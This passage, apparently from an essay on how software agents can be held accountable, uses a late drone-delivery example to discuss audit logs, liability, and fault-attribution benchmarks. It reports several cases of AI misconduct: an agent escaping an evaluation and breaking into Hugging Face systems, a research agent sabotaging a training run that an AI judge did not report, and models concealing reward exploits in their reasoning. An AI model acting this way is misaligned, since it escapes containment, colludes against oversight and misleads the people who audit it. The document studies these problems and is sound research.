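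C's owner could instead log the model's output as an input, just as H's console logs a button press. A witness could then replay the rest of C's program and check, for example, that it obtained approval before spending money. But the witness couldn't tell whether the model made a good decision. Even a perfect replay of the model wouldn't show this, because if the model tends to mislead customers, the reference copy will produce the same misleading output and the witness will find no fault.

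An auditor therefore needs explicit rules to check the log against. Nian and colleagues restrict their method to rules that a program can check, such as one requiring an agent to get user approval before using a particular tool. The method can't check a rule against disclosing anything that could identify a customer, because an auditor would have to interpret what the agent wrote. A rule that C must treat the shop honestly would presumably be even harder to check.

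For rules that a program can check, Nian and colleagues set out five dimensions that a record must satisfy.

| Dimension | What the auditor must establish | Example from the delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened | The full text and time of each message |
| Lifecycle coverage | The context in which it happened | Whether an earlier attempt to send the notice failed |
| Policy checkability | Whether the record settles if someone broke a rule | The times of both the closure and the notice |
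| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible | Who closed the route and who had to tell C |
| Evidence integrity | Whether the record is trustworthy | Signatures and hashes on the entries |

A check can end in "comply", "violate" or "undecidable", and one missing item can make a rule undecidable however much else the log contains. If nobody recorded when H closed the route, even a complete log of the messages between H and C wouldn't show whether the notice came within five minutes.

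Nian and colleagues argue that most existing systems fall well short of this standard. A scan of six open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, 269 of them rated critical. They acknowledge that security flaws are only indirect evidence about record-keeping. More directly, they report that only two of the approaches they surveyed protect their records against tampering.

They also tested what an auditor can recover without logs. Their method hides a statistical signal in each agent's choice of words, which an auditor with the right key can use to work out who wrote what. With four to six agents, it attributed between 82 and 87 per cent of the text correctly. This would help if somebody pasted the work of several agents into one document, but it can't establish whether any agent broke a rule.

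All these results come from tools that Nian and colleagues built themselves, and the group has not yet carried out a complete audit of a working system. The results are reasonable evidence that agents can keep trustworthy records with little overhead, but they do not yet show that an auditor could use those records to reach a sound verdict on a real failure.

### What one agent can prove about another

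A signature proves only that someone with a particular key signed the message. To hold the carrier to C's promise, S also needs evidence that the key belongs to C and that C was allowed to make the promise. A certificate can provide the first piece of evidence by tying the key to C's identity.

A signed mandate, in which a principal authorises an agent to act on its behalf, usually within limits, can provide the second. Nian and colleagues describe a 2025 proposal by South and colleagues for delegation tokens of this kind, which combine a signature with limits that software can read. They point out that a token covers only the moment of authorisation and not what the agent does afterwards.

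The messages themselves need signatures too. A protocol for exchanging messages lets two agents understand each other, but without signatures either could later deny what it said. S can prove different things with each kind of evidence:

| What S has | What S can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A certificate for C's key | Which agent the key belongs to | Whether the carrier authorised C to make promises |
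| A mandate signed by the carrier | That C could promise deliveries within set limits | Whether C stayed within them |
| C's signed promise | That C agreed to deliver by 17:00 | Whether the medicine arrived |
| C's signed acknowledgment | That C received a message from S | What C did about it |
| C's signed, hash-chained log | What C recorded, and in what order | Whether the entries are true |

This evidence can also protect the agent under suspicion. When C tells S that the dispatcher's notice came late, C can forward the notice with the authenticators from H's console, so that S can check them instead of relying on C's word.

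Longer chains are harder because Aegis records which agent carried out an action, but not the full series of agents that passed the task along. In the delivery, the shop, the carrier, the drone's operator and the dispatcher would each hold part of the record, and some would have commercial reasons not to share it. Nian and colleagues list two unsolved problems: how to record the whole chain when agents run on different software, and how several parties could reach a joint verdict without any one of them seeing everything.

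### Whether accountability needs a trace

Chopra and Singh are criticizing a later paper by Haeberlen, on cloud computing, when they object that traceability is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. Their examples are the nurse who leaks a patient's file and Bob, who acts for Alice.

The objection is more convincing against simple logging than against PeerReview or the cryptographic definition, which both record who did what and compare it with a rule. But Chopra and Singh are still right that proof isn't sufficient. A PeerReview verdict doesn't establish who is entitled to an explanation, and the exposed node has no chance to give one. The log would prove the breach just as firmly if H sent the notice late because it was steering two drones away from a collision as it would if H had forgotten.

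It is less clear whether accountability requires proof. Nian and colleagues claim that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, but this nearly follows from their definition of accountability as the ability to determine compliance and assign responsibility. Under Chopra and Singh's definition, the carrier owes the shop an explanation even if nobody kept a log.

The best reply to Chopra and Singh uses their own requirement that both parties can observe whatever a norm refers to. H's promise refers to the time of the closure. In an open system, H might deny having closed the route at 16:20. Without evidence, C would still have the right to complain, but it couldn't show the exchange that its complaint was justified.

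In practice, this requires evidence of the breach, though not a trace of every action. The patient has to show that the file came from the hospital, but can leave the hospital to find out which nurse leaked it.

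## The view that only people and organisations can be accountable

Sceptics about accountable software would treat the late delivery like the leaked patient file. The shop can hold the carrier to account for the late medicine, and the carrier can find out what its programs did. S, C and D exchange messages that help with this, but on the sceptical view they owe each other nothing, so saying that D must answer for its silence is a figure of speech, like blaming a car for not starting.

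*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) assumes that institutions can be legally and morally responsible but that AI systems can be neither. It describes the moral part of this assumption as the prevailing view among philosophers. Chopra and Singh also allow only people and organisations to be parties to a norm, but this is a rule of their model, whereas the sceptics argue that software couldn't be a party even if a designer wanted it to be.

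### A demand needs someone who can recognise it

One sceptical argument from moral philosophy draws on P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment", which describes two ways of regarding another person. Normally we take the participant attitude, and respond to someone's good or ill will with gratitude or resentment. Sometimes we take the objective attitude, and regard the person as somebody to manage, treat or train. The Open University's teaching material on the essay gives children and addicts as examples of people we may see this way because of who or how they are. Strawson thought we could negotiate with someone we regarded in this way, but couldn't really reason with them.

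S and C negotiate all day, but if C turns out to have a fault, the carrier's engineers will patch it and nobody will resent C. Followers of Strawson could say that the engineers are managing C by patching it, and that the carrier never held C to account.

Stephen Darwall developed this idea in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006). Suppose somebody is standing on your foot. You could point out that pain is bad and that they are well placed to end it, or you could demand that they move because it is your foot and they have no right to stand on it. The demand assumes that they can recognise your authority to make it and act for that reason. For Darwall, holding someone accountable means addressing them in this way. When C questions D, D checks that C is on its list of authorised account-takers and returns a reply. Darwall would presumably deny that this amounts to recognising C's right to ask.

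*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* gives the simpler reason that AI systems can't choose not to act as they do. On this view, D had to stay silent because a 45-minute delay was under its 60-minute limit. This argument is weaker than it seems, because people's choices may have causes too, and Strawson wrote his essay partly to show that we needn't stop holding people responsible even if their choices are caused.

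Cranefield and Oren reply to arguments of this kind by asking what accountability is for. If it only satisfies a human desire to feel empowered, there may be no point in building it into agents that never deal with people. If it makes the whole system work better, software agents can provide that benefit whether or not they are moral agents. When C persuades D to lower its 60-minute limit, later deliveries improve even if D doesn't understand C's authority.

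The moral tradition partly supports this reply. McGeer (2014) argues that Strawson himself defended our practice of holding people responsible partly by its consequences. Darwall instead reads Strawson as holding that the good that blame would do is the wrong kind of reason for thinking someone deserves it. These positions are compatible if good effects can justify having a practice without justifying blame in a particular case. The functional reply can then give S and C good reason to run an accountability process even if C isn't a moral agent and can't wrong S.

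The functional definition also leaves out one purpose of accountability, preventing concentrations of power. Bovens lists this among three purposes of public accountability, alongside controlling government and helping the administration learn. Cranefield and Oren keep control and learning, but consider the other purpose probably less relevant to multi-agent systems. A sceptic could answer that it is the most relevant of the three. A carrier with thousands of agents may have great power over small shops, and its agents could explain themselves to one another perfectly without limiting that power.

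### A test that companies can pass

People routinely hold companies responsible, even though a company can't feel guilt. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit defend this practice in *Group Agency* (2011), where they set conditions that any agent, human or not, must meet to be held responsible. The agent must face a choice that matters morally, have the understanding and evidence to judge whether its options are right or wrong, and have enough control to choose between them. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) applies these conditions to AI.

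The carrier could meet all three of List and Pettit's conditions when it decides which deliveries get a backup van. D faces a morally significant choice when it carries medicine past a closed route, and it has some control over what it sends. But it only compares 45 with 60, so it lacks the understanding that the conditions require.

C is harder to classify if it is a language-model agent, because it could write a sensible paragraph on why medicine should come before books. *Beyond Personhood* finds it unclear whether one vision-language model, a program that works with images and text, meets the conditions of moral significance and understanding. The paper also accepts that current or future systems may be able to represent complex moral judgments.

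Sceptics can reply that companies pass the test only because people work in them. Somebody at the carrier can read the shop's complaint and see that it is justified, whereas D has no people in it who could do the same. This is a good reply, but List and Pettit argue that a group can reach a judgment that differs from its members' judgments, so its capacity to judge depends on how it is organised as well as on who belongs to it. If they are right, sceptics need a further argument to show that an organised set of programs could never have the same capacity. The comparison with companies therefore doesn't show that D passes the test, but it makes permanently excluding software harder to defend.

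### Having something to lose

DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, makes a different sceptical argument that does not depend on a theory of minds. It is based on what happens to people after they misuse their authority. His setting is scientific computing at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where a software agent might have to rescue a failed physics simulation. The agent could make the job finish by loosening a numerical tolerance or switching off a diagnostic, but either step could hide the evidence that the physics had gone wrong.

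A scientist who loosened a tolerance knowing it would hide a problem could suffer for it later, and that prospect affects the choice. The software agent has no career or professional standing to protect. Engineers may retrain it or shut it down afterwards, but DeBardeleben counts this as engineering feedback, because it put no pressure on the agent when it chose. He calls the difference "accountability asymmetry". Better foresight wouldn't remove it, because an agent may predict that a looser tolerance will hide the problem and still choose it if finishing the job earns a high enough reward.

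In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) finds problems with applying each of the usual ways of disciplining human agents to AI agents. Dismissal is disruptive if the agent does high-stakes work, and might fail if the agent can resist being shut down. Legal penalties and damage to reputation work on people because people have interests that AI agents may not share.

Even an agent with suitable interests might escape the penalty. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that people can't easily change their bodies or social relationships to avoid a sanction, and calls this "identity friction". Software has very little of it, so the operator could delete the copy of D that flew the medicine and launch another under a new name within seconds.

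The usual reply is that software agents can be given something to lose. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* suggests requiring an AI agent to have a "digital peculium", which is registered capital or insurance to cover the damage it might cause. The name comes from the fund that a Roman master let a slave manage. Suppose the operator had to deposit $1,000 for D, and the late medicine cost the shop $200. The fund could compensate the shop even if D had no information about it, but it would deter D only if D cared about the balance or needed the money for something it was trying to do.

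Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, want deterrence as well. They ask what would happen if a Wal-Mart employee went on a murderous rampage and the law could hold only Wal-Mart liable. The company often couldn't have known of the employee's plans, while the employee could easily have chosen not to kill anyone. They think that the people who make and use AI agents will often be in Wal-Mart's position, because checking every decision would cost more than the agents were worth.

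They distinguish two kinds of identity that the law would need. "Thin" identity ties each action to a human principal. "Thick" identity identifies a lasting AI agent with coherent goals, so that the agent that acted can be penalised. To provide both, they propose the A-corp, a legal entity that people own and AI systems run. It could hold money and computing power, make contracts and be sued, and it would act only through a secure digital certificate.

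Their argument for deterrence runs as follows:

1. An AI agent needs resources, above all computing power, to achieve almost any goal.
2. An A-corp that causes harm may have to pay damages, and then has fewer resources.
3. The AI systems in charge therefore have a reason to prevent harm, and to share control only with systems that have the same goals.
4. A-corps that share control carelessly waste their resources and go out of business.

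This argument requires AI systems to have fairly stable goals that a fine would frustrate, though it doesn't require them to have feelings. D seems to have no goals beyond its current flight. The last step also describes a long-run equilibrium, and badly run A-corps could do a lot of damage before they failed.

DeBardeleben and Kolt think that giving agents such interests could backfire. An agent that values its own money may put that money before its principal's interests, and an agent that wants to keep running may resist shutdown. DeBardeleben adds that an agent might conceal defects to keep its authority, and could then no longer be trusted to account for its actions. Experiments are needed to establish how agents respond to penalties.

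An A-corp would also be an organisation, though it would consist mostly of programs. If legislators created one, a sceptic could still maintain that only people and organisations are accountable.

### Where the blame goes

Sceptics also worry about who gains when people blame software. In July 2026, an AI agent escaped from an OpenAI security evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days, which no person had directed individually. Some accounts described the models as "going rogue", but DeBardeleben argues that this puts accountability in the wrong place. OpenAI had told the system to pursue advanced exploitation, reduced its tendency to refuse such work, and relied on containment that failed. On the available evidence, the agent was still pursuing its assigned task. Calling the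 model rogue makes a better-behaved model seem like the remedy and draws attention away from the decisions that gave it so much reach.

Responsibility for an accident may also fall on a person who had little control over what an automated system did. Elish (2019) reached this finding in *Moral Crumple Zones* by studying several high-profile accidents involving automated systems and the media coverage of them. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, explains that a car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the driver, while a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

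H could easily end up in this position. H's notice was late, and H is the only person named in the log. Suppose the exchange required H to watch 40 drones at once and send every closure notice by hand. H would still have broken the promise, but the exchange would have made it very hard to keep.

*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) would assign all responsibility to people who have both discretion and an aversion to punishment. Someone in a moral crumple zone has only the aversion. D has some discretion but presumably no aversion, and an overloaded H has the aversion but little discretion. The managers who decided how many drones one dispatcher should watch have both.

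The best reply to this argument is that people need accounts from software to find those managers. If D can report only that it sent no message, an inquiry may well stop at H, but if D can also report its 60-minute rule, somebody can ask who chose 60 minutes. The robots' answers in the earthquake story served as evidence in this way, and the investigation of the real Hugging Face attack also depended on reconstructing what the agent did.

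### Chains of delegation

Finding the responsible people gets harder when agents delegate to other agents. In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind consider a chain in which one agent delegates a task to a second, which passes part of it to a third. The first agent has no contract with the third and may be unable to monitor it. The second may also withhold the third's identity.

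Tomašev and colleagues propose that each agent check the one directly below it. In the delivery, C would check D's flight and send S a short, signed report on it. S would then check C's own work and whether C had checked D properly. Liability would follow the contracts in the same order. If D's failure cost the shop money, the shop would claim from the carrier, which would claim from the drone's operator. They insist that no agent can escape accountability by blaming a subcontractor.

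Long chains cause trouble even when every agent follows its instructions. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" for the range of instructions that somebody carries out without thinking. If each agent in a chain has a wide zone, a small misunderstanding can pass through many agents. S may know that a patient is waiting, but C receives only a deadline, and D only a route and a parcel. Nothing in the job that reaches the drone shows why a 45-minute delay would matter.

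The user at the top of a chain of agents can't reasonably audit every agent at the bottom, and Tomašev and colleagues warn of an "accountability vacuum" in between. They propose "liability firebreaks", points in the chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down or stop and ask its human principal for fresh authority.

Both options have a weakness. C has no money, so its acceptance of liability matters only if the carrier backs it. And if C keeps asking the shopkeeper for authority, the shopkeeper may start to approve every request without reading it. Tomašev and colleagues warn against putting people into a chain merely to absorb liability, which a carelessly designed firebreak could do.

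*RAILS* (2026), a proposal for settling transactions between agents, proposes assessing delegation in its own right. In its example, an agent that has to book freight capacity below a fee ceiling asks a broker agent to find it, and the broker asks a carrier agent to make the booking. The venue performs as agreed, so any fault lies among the agents. Each agent has a "Passport" that records how well it performed, whom it delegated to and on what terms. C's record would therefore be worse for hiring D without any promise to report closures, even though C reacted quickly at 16:50.

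Current technology doesn't support chains of delegated authority well. *AI Identity* (2026) examines OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard that lets a person authorise a program to act for them. The standard works for a single step, but the link to the person is lost when the program passes its authority on. Methods that would narrow the permissions and sign each step were not yet in production use. Until they are, an agent three steps down the chain could cause harm that nobody can trace to a responsible person.

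Nian and colleagues propose measuring the problem by the share of an agent system's actions for which an auditor can recover the whole chain. If an auditor could trace only 4 of 10 actions back to the user who started the task, the score would be 0.4. Sceptics have as much reason as anyone to want a high score, because if only people and organisations can be accountable, someone has to establish which ones are accountable.

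### What the law does with a software agent

According to *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, no legal system treats AI systems as legal persons, so the shop can't sue C. American rules on liability for human agents give some idea of whom it could sue. Arbel and colleagues take these rules from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's summary of the law. Principals are liable for harmful conduct that they authorised or later approved (section 7.04). They are also liable for their own negligence in choosing, supervising or controlling an agent (section 7.05), and the Minnesota courts applied a similar rule to careless hiring in *Ponticas v. K.M.S. Investments* (1983). But an employer isn't automatically liable for what an employee does independently and not to serve any purpose of the employer (section 7.07). The California courts declined on that ground to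 hold a hospital vicariously liable for an employee's sexual assault in *Lisa M. v. Henry Mayo Newhall Memorial Hospital* (1995).

Under section 7.01, human agents remain liable for their own wrongs even when their employer is not. Software can't be held liable, so if a court treated D like an employee acting on its own account, the shop might have nobody to sue unless a person or company had been negligent. Courts could avoid this by treating D as equipment. DeBardeleben notes that we already hold people and organisations responsible for the design and use of autopilots and medical devices.

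He accepts much of this approach but thinks liability alone comes too late. It determines who pays after a failure, but something else has to stop the bad action beforehand. He recommends that the process proposing an action never be its only reviewer, and that risky actions require separate approval. A company's liability gives it a reason to install such checks.

### From the drone to its developer

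Suppose the developer shipped D with the 60-minute limit as a default, which the operator could have changed but didn't. A full inquiry into D's silence would then cover questions at three levels.

| Who answers | The question | Where the answer is |
|---|---|---|
| D | What did D know at 16:20, and why did it send nothing? | In D's trace, which contains the expected delay and the rule |
| The operator | Why did it let D carry medicine under a 60-minute limit? | In its contracts and in what its staff knew. D's trace contains the limit but no reason for keeping it |
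| The developer | Why was 60 minutes the default, and did anyone test it on urgent deliveries? | In design documents, test results and complaints from other customers, which the operator may never have seen |

Accountability between agents can't replace asking the questions in the lower two rows. D could explain its reasoning completely and honestly and still be unable to say why the operator trusted it with medicine. D also can't recall a product or pay for the harm.

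Accountability between agents could, however, dilute organisational accountability, especially when it works well. Suppose C questions D, D agrees to a 15-minute limit for C's deliveries, and C closes the matter in a few seconds. If the developer has sold 400 other drones with the same default, they will all keep it, and no person will have learned of the problem. A clumsier system might have sent the complaint to the operator's staff, who might have called the developer.

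An agent that receives other agents' accounts of their actions may also decide not to pass on what it finds. DeBardeleben describes simulated experiments by Anthropic in which a research agent sabotaged a training run that it opposed. An AI judge reviewed the record and did not report the sabotage because it shared the agent's objection. People who see only the cases that agents escalate may therefore miss the most important ones.

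Whether agents' accounts support organisational accountability therefore depends largely on who receives them. One sensible rule would be that when an account traces a failure to a setting, it must reach whoever is responsible for that setting, even if the agents have already fixed the problem. C and D could still settle the delivery in seconds. The operator and the developer would also learn that the 60-minute limit had failed, and a regulator could later ask what they did about it.

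### What would settle the dispute

Part of the disagreement is about words. If everyone agreed to say that software agents "report" and that only people and organisations "account", C would still need a trace, S could still question it and ask for a new rule, and the carrier would still owe any compensation. Cranefield and Oren's research would be just as useful, and the sceptics could keep "accountable" for parties that can deserve blame or pay damages.

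The new vocabulary wouldn't settle whether software agents can be deterred. To find out, researchers could give agents funds that they need for later tasks, make some of them pay for the harm they cause, and see whether those agents take more care or just hide more of the harm.

Researchers could also test for displacement by giving investigators the same set of failures, some with the agents' accounts and some without. They could then count how often each inquiry traced a failure to a decision by the operator or developer, and how often it stopped at the software or the nearest worker. Sceptics would have a strong practical case against relying on the accounts if investigators who had them stopped earlier. If the accounts instead led investigators to the organisations more often, concern about displacement would become a reason to build agents that can explain themselves.

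The argument from capacity is the hardest to test. If an agent complied with justified demands and refused unjustified ones, even when its reward was the same either way, that would be some evidence that it could tell them apart. Darwall's followers could still object that it had only learned which demands people consider justified.

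## Whether an agent's account can be believed and the fault located

When C asks why no report came at 16:20, D cites its 60-minute rule. If D is a conventional program that copies its answer from its trace, C can trust the answer as much as it trusts the trace. But if D is a language-model agent, it writes the answer after the event, the same way it writes any other text. The answer may describe why D didn't report, or it may just be the kind of explanation people usually give.

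This doubt affects every view of accountability between agents. A right to an explanation is of little use if the explanation is made up, and a false report can lead to fixing the wrong part of the system. Even a true account may not locate the fault, because D knows only its own part in what happened that afternoon.

### Stated reasons and the reasons that counted

Researchers can test whether a model states its real reason for an answer by planting that reason themselves. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked two language models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch, so a full explanation should mention it. On average,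 Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of such cases, and DeepSeek R1's did so in 39 per cent.

The same researchers trained a model on questions where the scoring rewarded a planted wrong answer. The model learned to exploit this flaw on more than 99 per cent of the questions, but in most settings its reasoning mentioned the exploit less than 2 per cent of the time.

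These results come from early-2025 models and concern the reasoning they wrote before answering, whereas C wants an explanation afterwards. A model can also easily leave out a hint, because it can use one without writing out any steps. A model that has to plan a long task in writing can presumably leave out less. But D's 60-minute rule works much like a hint, since it settles the matter in one step. The results mainly give C reason to doubt that an account is complete, though the reasons it does state may be true.

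Training can make an agent's account of its own conduct more honest. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5 Thinking to follow each answer with a separate report on whether it had obeyed its instructions. They scored the report only for honesty, so an admission couldn't lower the answer's score. In tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model broke its instructions and then failed to admit it in about 4 per cent of cases. The 4 per cent is a share of all the cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so the share of misconduct it failed to confess must have been higher.

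### Credit and blame in pairs of agents

An inquiry may also ask an agent how responsible it was for a joint result. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) put this question to 800 agents, all copies of Llama-3.3-70B with different instructions about taking risks. The agents played a foraging game that 764 people had already played. Each player chose one of nine locations, and those with larger rewards carried a greater risk of attack by a predator. After 120 rounds alone, the agents played 60 rounds in pairs. Each pair foraged at the midpoint of its two choices and shared the result. Each agent then divided the credit or blame between itself and its partner.

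Like people, the agents moved towards their partners' choices and claimed more credit for successes than blame for failures. This bias was smaller in the agents (0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1) than in people (0.081). People who gave more weight to their partner's rewards when choosing also showed less of the bias. Among the agents this link was weak, and it disappeared once the researchers controlled for how far apart the partners' choices were. Okada and colleagues conclude that the agents' judgments of responsibility were largely independent of their willingness to compromise, and they warn against relying on self-reports for oversight.

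The warning is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't show that the agents' judgments were false. An agent took more responsibility when it had made the riskier choice, about as consistently as people did, so its judgments followed a real feature of its conduct. But they didn't predict how far it would accommodate a partner. If C and D were agents of this kind, D's admission that it was largely to blame would be poor evidence that it would act differently on the next flight. The study covers only one fairly old model, so other agents may be more consistent.

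### How much each act mattered

Suppose that all the accounts are true. C then knows that D kept silent and that H's notice came late, but not how much each of these contributed to the delay. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a measure in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004):

degree of responsibility = 1 / (1 + *k*)

Here *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the result depend on the act. The degree is 1 if the result already depended on the act (*k* = 0), and 0 if the act had nothing to do with the result.

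When a candidate wins a vote by 11 to 0, no single voter could have changed the result. If five voters had switched sides, the candidate would have won by 6 to 5, and any one of the remaining six could then have reversed the result. So *k* is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6.

In the delivery, a prompt message from either H or D would have been enough on its own. H's lateness and D's silence were therefore each decisive without any other change, so each agent has a degree of 1.

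| Case | *k* | Degree for each party | Sum of the degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each voter in an 11–0 vote | 5 | 1/6 | 11/6 |
| Each winning voter in a 6–5 vote | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| H and D in the delivery | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| H and D, if C had needed both messages before sending a van | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

Each degree measures how close a single act came to deciding the result. Several acts can each be decisive, so the degrees aren't shares of a fixed total and don't have to add up to 1. They suit an inquiry into how to prevent the next failure, since C can learn from them that fixing either message would have been enough, but they don't suit an exchange dividing a $200 bill between the dispatcher and the drone's operator.

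For that purpose, the Shapley value from game theory gives shares that do add up. Each party's share is the average difference it makes when the parties correct their conduct one after another, taken over every possible order. If H sends its notice before D sends its message, H saves the delivery and D adds nothing, and the reverse holds if D goes first. Each therefore gets a share of 1/2 and pays $100. The shares would also be 1/2 if C had needed both messages, so the Shapley value doesn't distinguish the two cases, whereas Chockler and Halpern's measure does.

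Both calculations depend on which acts the inquiry includes. If C could have called the drone every 10 minutes, C's failure to do so also has a degree of 1. H's decision to close the route presumably does too, although H was entitled to close it. The measure identifies acts that contributed to the outcome, but the inquiry still needs norms to determine which of them were wrong.

In 1980, the political scientist Dennis Thompson called a related difficulty "the problem of many hands". When many officials contribute to a decision, it can be hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for it. Under Chockler and Halpern's measure, each agent in a unanimous vote of 101 has a degree of responsibility of only 1/51, so a large group can do harm even though no single agent's act matters much. In the delivery, however, two or three parties are each fully responsible, and each can truthfully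 say that another could have prevented the delay. In both situations, an agent giving an account can easily shift the blame to others.

### Blame depends on what the agent knew

Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility it could have expected for its act, given what it believed beforehand. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows who has it. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

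At 16:20, D had a route and a parcel but may have known nothing of the 17:00 deadline. Suppose that it put the chance that its silence would make the delivery late at 0.1. Its blame is then:

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1

If H knew that the closed route was full of urgent parcels and put the same chance at 0.6, H's blame is 0.6. The two agents' blame differs greatly, even though they are equally responsible for the delay. An agent could exploit this to reduce its blame by deliberately learning as little as possible. Chockler and Halpern's approach allows an inquiry to prevent this by basing blame on what the agent ought to have known.

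Judging blame therefore requires evidence of what D believed, which is the hardest kind to check. Logs can show when D sent messages, but they may not record its beliefs. If D is a language model, C may be able to get only D's own statement about what it believed at 16:20.

### Finding the fault in a failed run

Since 2025, researchers have tested whether software can use the log of a failed team of language-model agents to identify which agent caused the failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the first widely used test. It contains 184 failures from 127 systems, one built by hand and the rest assembled by a program. Three experts spent about 84 hours marking the agent responsible for each failure and the step where it made the decisive error.

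They define an error as decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. In Chockler and Halpern's terms, such an error has a degree of responsibility of 1. If a run contains several decisive errors, they attribute the failure to the earliest one.

The researchers then had language models, mainly GPT-4o, look for the errors in three ways. Reading the whole log at once was the best way to find the agent responsible, with an accuracy of 53.5 per cent, compared with about 21 per cent for random guessing averaged the same way. Reading one step at a time was the best way to find the step where the error occurred, but its accuracy of 14.2 per cent was barely above the roughly 12 per cent for guessing. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, step accuracy fell to nearly zero for all three methods.

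Part of the difficulty was that the logs recorded what agents produced but not what they had received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that at least 21 per cent of the Who&When failures could not be reliably attributed from such logs. They built a test, TraceElephant, from 220 new failures with full records. Using the full records, their method identified the responsible agent in 65.9 per cent of cases and the faulty step in 30.3 per cent. Without the agents' inputs and the description of the system, the figures fell to 54 and 17 per cent. When the method had the full records and could also re-run the system from a suspicious step, step accuracy rose to 33.3 per cent. In all these runs the method was given the correct answer to the original task, and it did somewhat worse without it.

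Among the best results of 2026 on the original test are those of *FALAT* (2026), which traces how later steps depended on earlier ones.

| Method | Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best method for each column | Who&When, average over both types of system | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, with re-runs | TraceElephant | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| *FALAT* | Who&When, systems assembled by a program | 68.0% | 46.0% |
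| *FALAT* | Who&When, system built by hand | 73.0% | 29.1% |

Progress since then looks uneven. *ReCast* (2026) reports a step accuracy of 84 per cent on one collection of failures, but only 36 and 27 per cent on two parts of TraceElephant. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) reports that attribution is nearly solved for the single-agent runs in a newer test, and so uses only the runs with several agents. Attribution is therefore weak mostly when agents work in teams.

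Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, explain why it is hard to locate a fault in a team of agents. One agent's error may become visible only after two others have worked on the result. A later agent may also correct an error, in which case it did no harm. The relevant steps are scattered among other work, and agents repeat or rephrase one another's text. The paper's method starts from the final result and works back through the handoffs. In each of four settings, it was roughly 2 to 3 percentage points more accurate than the most accurate rival and used 66 to 90 per cent fewer tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

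A method can also blame the right agent for the wrong step. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that, on the hand-built system, GPT-4o named the right agent in about 60 per cent of cases but the right step in only 7 per cent. An exchange could hardly ask D for a remedy on that basis. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) adds that the position of the marked step distorts the scores. If the marked errors tend to come early, for instance, a method can do well by always guessing an early step, so a fair comparison has to subtract the score from such guessing.

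### When experts name different culprits

These percentages were calculated as if every failure had one right answer. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to mark every step that had helped to cause each of 289 failures, without requiring them to agree. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, 16.2 per cent were marked by all three and 56.1 per cent by only one. The experts disagreed partly because they had different ideas of a good plan. If an agent writes code before searching the web, an expert who expected a search first will see a mistake where another sees a reasonable choice.

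According to In and colleagues, language models seemed bad at locating faults only because earlier tests accepted a single answer. They asked models for several opinions, ranked the suspected steps by how often the models named them, and compared the result with the experts' ranking. On long runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44, where 1 is a perfect match and random rankings score 0.13. On short runs, it scored 0.79, compared with 0.31 for random rankings. Combining opinions from different companies' models worked better than asking one model several times.

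This supports using models to list suspect steps. It is weaker evidence that they can find causes, because when only one expert marked a step, that expert may have been wrong. Even if people disagree over plans and what D should have done, there is still a fact about whether the medicine would have arrived on time if D had sent a message.

In the delivery, who is at fault depends on the definition chosen. D's silence began at 16:20, and H's promise ran out at 16:25. Both errors were decisive, so Zhang and colleagues' rule would place the fault with D, whose error came first. If a later party has the job of catching an earlier mistake, Chen and colleagues instead blame the step at which that party misses its chance. H had promised to tell C about closures, so their rule would probably place the fault with H. An exchange that adopted either rule would assign no fault to one of the two, and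 under the first rule that would be H, which broke its promise.

### Asking each agent separately

An account-taker can ask the agents who they think was at fault instead of giving the log to an outside judge. Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues tried this with three language models in *POIROT* (2026). Each agent reviewed its own part of the failed run, wrote a report on itself and the others, and then voted in private on which components had caused the failure. On 121 failures from Who&When, agents running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash identified the culprit in 55.4 per cent of cases, compared with 30.6 per cent for a single judge that read the whole log. In a simulated trading firm with 12 agents, the figures were 85.3 and 53.9 per cent. The agents' votes were more accurate than the single judge in all nine combinations of model and test, but the method used 5 to 23 times as many tokens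 in the tests where the researchers measured its full token use.

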